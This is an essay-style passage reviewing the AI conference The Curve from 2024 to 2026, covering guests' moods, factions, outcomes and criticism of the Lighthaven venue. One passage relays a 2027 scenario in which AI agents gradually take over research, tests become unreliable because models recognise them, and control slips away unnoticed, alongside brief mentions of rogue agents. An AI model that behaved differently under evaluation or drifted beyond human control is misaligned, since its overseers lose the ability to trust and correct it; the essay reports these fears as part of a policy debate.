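Few guests left a record of the mood in 2024. Newton found plenty of existential dread, but the questions he listed in Platformer were still open, such as whether to speed AI up or slow it down and how to weigh the risks of releasing models openly. Dave Kasten, an AI policy consultant, told the organisers in a comment they printed in Second Thoughts that he came away understanding in much more detail how people as different as Clark, Kokotajlo and Ball see things. Leicht recalled that Ball had called the AI debate of that time a "Republic of Letters", which suggests thinkers exchanging arguments at some leisure. Mowshowitz also remembered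 2024 as a year of debating trade-offs.

By October 2025 that had changed, though guests were gloomy about different things. Pariser called the mood "convivial, affable, and slightly doomy". Mowshowitz began his review by calling the situation grim, mostly for political reasons: the influence of the chipmaker Nvidia and of technology companies opposed to regulation, fear of China, and an economy increasingly dependent on AI spending. Leicht felt hopeful inside the venue but thought the politics outside it were uglier. Pariser heard people inside and outside the labs predict that the public would come to hate AI companies at least as much as social media companies. Ball worried that a frightened society would preserve its existing institutions "in amber", which was nearly the opposite of what most safety advocates feared.

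Mowshowitz noted that many of the people with the most aggressive forecasts had lengthened them during 2025, from 2027 or 2028 to several years later, so shorter timelines were not the cause of this gloom.

Pariser's account of the October 2026 conference is much darker. He sensed near-panic beneath the sunny surface, which gave the weekend a "slightly dissociative quality". He attributed this partly to the Hugging Face incident. One AI lab leader told him that the incident had substantially increased his own concern that the labs would lose control. People who don't follow AI had also heard about the break-in, and guests knew that Americans in general weren't enthusiastic about the technology. Nobody seemed to have made a large breakthrough on the hardest problems, and guests had new ones to worry about, including swarms of agents and the beginnings of "autonomous rogue corporations". An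 influential lab employee said it felt like December 2019, when the first reports of Covid were coming from somewhere else.

Pariser's other reason was timelines, which shortened between his two accounts. In 2025 he gathered that recursive self-improvement was still some time off, possibly a few years or much longer. A year later, a panel on how to monitor and stop it opened with a scenario for 2027. Early in that year, agents write most of the code and people design the experiments. By the middle of the year agents run most of the experiments while people read summaries, and by the end agents set the research agenda. Tests stop being reliable because the models recognise them, and nobody ever decides to hand over control. Most people Pariser spoke to seemed to accept this timeline, and thought recursive self-improvement would begin in earnest within three to six months unless something changed.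 After hearing a rival's plan for keeping AI under control, a friend at a major lab told him that every lab had a plan for the next 14 months but no reasonable one after that.

Toner had also changed her position since 2025, when she argued that jaggedness might be permanent. In 2026 she described a "minimum viable superintelligence" that could work alone for long periods and keep learning. She said it would be enormously powerful even if it stayed jagged. She still thought AI might never be good at braiding a child's hair or teaching someone a partner dance, but wondered whether that would matter.

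Newton also found the 2026 conference more urgent than earlier ones and gave similar reasons, so Pariser's impression has some support. But a panel on stopping recursive self-improvement presumably attracts people who think it is about to start. No one like Lee, who sat on a panel with a sceptic in 2025, has published a comparable account of the 2026 conference. Toner, whom Pariser considers careful with her words, thought her minimum viable superintelligence was perhaps five to ten years away.

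## Praise for bringing factions together, and criticism of the venue and guest list

Guests who praise The Curve usually credit it with getting people to talk who otherwise wouldn't. That praise is deserved only if the guests already disagree, they discuss what they disagree on, and those discussions make some difference after the conference. The evidence is strongest for the first condition, weaker for the second, and weakest for the third.

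Much of the praise appears in eight testimonials that the organisers requested for Second Thoughts after the 2025 edition. The organisers ended the page by thanking "constructive critics like Boaz", presumably Boaz Barak of OpenAI, a guest at the conference. Although the organisers requested them, the testimonials are useful because several contributors described whom they talked to and what they agreed on, details that readers can compare with other guests' accounts.

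### How far the guests disagreed

The guests had varied backgrounds. The operations volunteer's post, *Reflections on The Curve 2025*, names Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, alongside the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister. The Golden Gate Institute for AI also lists Joe Allen, who covers transhumanism for Steve Bannon's show, War Room. Sabrina Ross, Meta's privacy policy director, had two conversations about education in one afternoon, one with someone convinced that AI agents are its future and the other with Randi Weingarten of the teachers' union, who wants human teachers to stay in charge.

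Leicht wrote that many of the guests had been on opposite sides of the fight over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. That is better evidence of varied opinions than the guests' varied professions, since a film actor and a safety researcher may well fear the same things.

But most of the guests disagreed about what to do with a technology they all took very seriously. Leicht, who admires the conference, described them as "united by a fundamental understanding of this technology" and by a desire to see it fulfil its potential. He asked them to think twice before turning a political action committee on somebody "almost as optimistic about technology as yourself". That description plainly doesn't fit Allen, but it may well fit the safety advocates and accelerationists Leicht had in mind. If so, they disagreed less than their labels suggest.

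In Understanding AI, Lee described a spectrum from guests who were convinced that AGI was near to people who think AI is "not just overhyped but practically useless", and wrote that the second view wasn't as well represented. His one example from the conference was Gary Marcus, who doesn't fit that description perfectly. In a newspaper article that Lee quotes, Marcus wants companies to build specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, so his complaint is about general-purpose systems. The writer Ed Zitron, whom Lee also mentions, fits better. Zitron expected OpenAI to collapse within a few years because its models cost too much to run for the value they produce. Lee doesn't mention any guest who argued something so drastic.

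The organisers could reply that they never meant to invite sceptics, since they ask guests to expect that AI will be transformative. That reply has some merit, because a weekend about how to handle a transformation would gain little from somebody who denies that one is coming, and the view that AI is useless has become harder to defend since. But it means the conference can't claim to cover the whole argument about AI. As Hashim pointed out, many people outside the conference in October 2025 were asking whether the industry would ever earn its money back, and few of the people best able to argue that it wouldn't were there.

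Lambert wrote in Interconnects that he had expected more discussion of China's rise in open models, which anyone can download and run. Guests talked a good deal about Chinese chips but less about what the chips make possible, so he made open models a large theme of his own talk. A reader suggested in a comment that many guests might not have cared because the best models are closed American ones, and economic and military advantage comes mainly from the best models. Open models, on this view, matter much more to startups than to geopolitics. If the reader was right, the guests had a reasoned disagreement with Lambert, and The Curve would have been a good place to debate it.

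The 2026 guests were just as mixed by profession. Pariser listed safety activists, funders, politicians and organisers as well as researchers and lab executives, and mentioned a session with Ro Khanna, the congressman who represents Silicon Valley. But one panel he attended assumed that clearly superhuman AI would be in use by the third quarter of 2027. Someone with Lee's views could hardly have joined that discussion without first disputing the premise.

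### Whether they talked about what divided them

Sam Hammond, chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, was the most enthusiastic of the eight contributors. He wrote that at The Curve he found conservative think-tankers, Hollywood actors, union leaders and AI researchers working together on the same problems, though one might expect them to speak totally different languages. He was most surprised by how much these groups still had to learn from each other and "how low the barriers are to effective dialogue".

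The barriers may have been low because of who was there. The organisers say they want guests who are open to learning from one another, and people picked at random from the same professions might get on much less well. Hammond's observation is good evidence that such conversations are possible, but much weaker evidence that they would be easy elsewhere.

Hammond also compared the conference to the focus dial on a pair of binoculars, which lets people in Washington see what technologists in San Francisco see. The comparison sounds more like persuasion than exchange, because it implies that the technologists are already looking at the right thing. Other guests described learning in the opposite direction. The operations volunteer saw technical people learn about policy, and Ross wrote that the most searching questions about AI came from political scientists, educators, labour leaders and ethicists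 rather than engineers.

Ross also thought "doomers" and "bloomers", her word for people who expect extraordinary progress, often start from the same facts. Both want transparency, doomers because it may reveal early signs that a system is dangerous, and bloomers because it makes people trust AI and use it. She thought they differed in their "sense of pace, control, and trust". But the two sides argue mostly about pace and control, and people who favor transparency in general can still fight over what a company must disclose and what should happen if the disclosures are alarming.

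Mowshowitz thought the factions had changed since the first edition, which was billed as "doomers vs. accelerationists". Lambert described the second as a mix of Washington and San Francisco types. Mowshowitz compared the change to a television series in which the early villains join the heroes against a worse enemy. He meant this more or less as praise, but it also suggests that the old factions had put their quarrel aside without settling it. He wrote that accelerationists and worried people mostly got along because the rest of the world had "gone blind and mad", and that there was remarkably little direct debate about whether AI will kill everyone. He had no interest in such debates, since he thought most guests either already accepted the danger or were too committed to the view that AI is a normal technology to be worth arguing with.

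Deepfates, the guest who claimed to work for a rogue AI, was more critical. Deepfates thought the guests had sorted themselves into parallel worlds, and Mowshowitz agreed. Mowshowitz, who probably never spoke with Deepfates, suspected that Deepfates would be content for AI systems to end up ruling the world and that Deepfates looked down on people who objected. He conceded that strong disagreements of this kind "were present, but didn't get discussed".

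Good manners may be part of the reason. Mowshowitz rarely heard guests call anyone evil. He more often heard them call people deeply confused and likely to get everyone killed, but in both cases they meant people who weren't at the conference. When he remarked that polite confusion was the best reaction Deepfates could have hoped for, a reader replied that guests could have been both polite and pointed. The reader suggested asking Deepfates why, then asking for the reasons behind those reasons, and finally either saying that it seemed wrong or looking for a trade that would get Deepfates to do less of it. Another reader admitted that if they met employees of the leading labs, they would probably just scream and get thrown out. The organisers have good reason to prefer guests who won't disrupt the event, but choosing guests for their openness may also lead to fewer pointed conversations.

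Guests also challenged one another. Kokotajlo and Kapoor argued for three hours. After Achiam's talk, Clark, who worked for a rival company, asked him what Mowshowitz called an "armor piercing question". In a session on the White House's AI policy, held under the Chatham House Rule, everyone was careful and diplomatic, but Mowshowitz still heard polite versions of "what the hell are we doing?" One participant said that if America fell behind, it would probably be because it had failed to supply enough electricity, failed to attract the best researchers or sold its advantage in chips. Mowshowitz thought the government was on course to do all three. According to Leicht, guests disagreed about how serious a problem child safety was and which policies would help, but few of them attacked each other unfairly.

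Guests seem to have argued openly about forecasts and policy, but much less so about whether AI systems should replace people. Nobody was likely to change their mind about replacement over a weekend, though someone might about a forecast or a policy.

### What came of it

The clearest result of any edition is the Golden Gate Institute, which grew partly out of the first one. Most other results are plans or hopes that guests wrote about within weeks of the conference.

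At The Curve, Clark noticed that Bay Area alignment researchers and the hard right both feared AI could damage society so badly that companies should deploy it very carefully, and he thought they might form a coalition. He cited the "horseshoe theory", which holds that the far ends of the political spectrum are closer to each other than to the centre. The organisers printed Allen's testimonial directly after Clark's. Allen, a War Room editor, called the event "an incubator for ideological mutants" and placed it somewhere between a potluck dinner and a facility full of artificial wombs. He claimed to have protected his brain with tinfoil and to have enjoyed himself anyway. His willingness to come and listen, and his enjoyment of the event, give Clark's idea some support, but he didn't mention a coalition.

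Clark's alliance also conflicts with the bargain over federal and state rules that Leicht wanted safety advocates and accelerationists to strike. Leicht wanted the two groups to settle while they still had influence, before politicians who distrust technology altogether pushed both aside. He warned safety advocates against stirring up a "populist backlash" to defeat the accelerationists, and a pact with the hard right would come close to that. Two observant guests left the same weekend with nearly opposite strategies, which suggests that they had met a wide range of people but is little evidence that the factions were converging.

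Agreement may have been more likely on narrower subjects. Alexandra Givens was surprised to find leaders on the left and the right who shared her worry about AI assistants and privacy. They also understood that governments will try to obtain whatever data the companies store, and widely agreed that companies and lawmakers had handled internet privacy badly. She ended by asking whether shared concerns could lead to shared solutions. Weingarten hoped to use some of the ideas she had heard in her union's training for members.

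Leicht doubted that the nuance he admired would survive outside the venue, where politics was increasingly about thirty-second clips from Senate hearings and voters' anxieties before the midterm elections. He feared the guests would split into factions in the coming fights, with safety advocates joining a broad campaign for regulation, people worried about present harms joining opponents of the technology industry, and the optimists settling for a naive accelerationism. A few weeks after the conference he could already see both outcomes. A public call to prohibit superintelligence confirmed many people's worst suspicions about the safety movement, while angry posts about Anthropic and SB 53, California's new transparency law, made others doubt that accelerationists would ever compromise. Both sides were also raising money for political action committees. The anger over SB 53 also counts against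 Ross's hope that transparency would be easy common ground.

In Leicht's view, Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser, eased tensions in the same weeks with a thoughtful post about his disagreements with the safety movement, and many safety advocates replied just as thoughtfully. The Golden Gate Institute for AI later listed him as a speaker for 2026, by which time he had left the White House. His listing is a modest success for the conference, and almost the only sign in these accounts that it drew someone who had publicly questioned the safety movement's willingness to talk to others. It is unknown whether Krishnan came because of the exchange.

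Leicht wrote that if people could look back a year later on a period of détente, The Curve would have played "a vital part". By October 2026, however, Newton reported that lab leaders and the US government differed sharply on how close the danger was. Lab leaders were saying that a catastrophe might come as soon as the following year, while the government swung between something close to a licensing system and encouraging companies to go even faster. There was more agreement within the industry. Pariser wrote that more than 1,300 lab employees and leaders had signed a letter asking the government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI development. It would be a stretch to credit The Curve with the letter, given how much else had happened in between, and equally unfair to blame it for the government's position.

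### Insiders and their venue

Even people who like The Curve describe it as a gathering of insiders. Wang titled her essay for outsiders about the 2025 edition *The Room Where AI Happens* and, in the subtitle, called the conference "an AI insider gathering in Berkeley". According to Leicht, she looked across a table, saw President Biden's former AI adviser Ben Buchanan and concluded that this was where things happened. Leicht said that the Bay Area often makes visitors feel they have been missing a hidden conversation, and that this feeling is strongest at The Curve.

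The same closeness can look much worse to outsiders. After the first edition, an anonymous forum post described the conference as "organized and attended mostly by our very best friends", apparently a sarcastic reference to the rationalist community. The poster then quoted, without offering a counterargument, Newton's comments on the Hard Fork podcast about Eliezer Yudkowsky's session. Newton had said this group deserved a hearing because more than a decade ago it started making predictions about AI that basically came true, although he allowed that the technology might still hit a limit it hadn't foreseen.

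The jibe had some basis as a description of the organisers in 2024, since Rachel Weinberg had come from Manifest, another Lighthaven event. It is harder to say whether it was true of most guests that year. It was at best incomplete by 2025, when a teachers' union president, a Meta policy director and a War Room editor contributed testimonials.

Writers' descriptions of Lighthaven seem to depend on how comfortable they are there. Newton neutrally called it a "converted hotel", while Pariser found it "quirky and homey" in 2026, with a kitchen full of free snacks, protein powder and the meal-replacement drink Soylent. Mowshowitz considers it "always excellent". The Oakland Review of Books called it "the rationalists' compound" above an essay it ran three days before the 2026 conference.

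In that essay, *Public hands*, Cassie Thornton (2026) recounts going to an event at Lighthaven one Monday with a friend for "anthropology", their code for doing something disturbing. Thornton noticed how soft everyone's hands were, and portrays the people there as enjoying a world they have made for themselves without ever using those hands. Thornton is criticizing Lighthaven's regulars, and much of the criticism would apply to any comfortable gathering of people who work at computers. The visit took place before the third Curve opened, so the criticism applies to The Curve only to the extent that the same people go to both.

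Signed criticism of holding The Curve at Lighthaven seems to be scarce. A serious case could be made against it, because the conference promises all sides a fair hearing but meets in a building that belongs to one of the communities in the dispute. An accelerationist might reasonably feel like an outsider there. Newton hinted at something similar in 2026 when he described The Curve as the "relatively friendly confines" in which speakers had raised the idea of limiting AI's intelligence, though he was describing the audience more than the building. On the other hand, the living rooms and firepits suit the small conversations that guests most often praise, and Leicht found common ground there between "all corners" of the debate about frontier AI policy. His impression can't settle the question, because he couldn't have met anyone there who had stayed away because of the venue.
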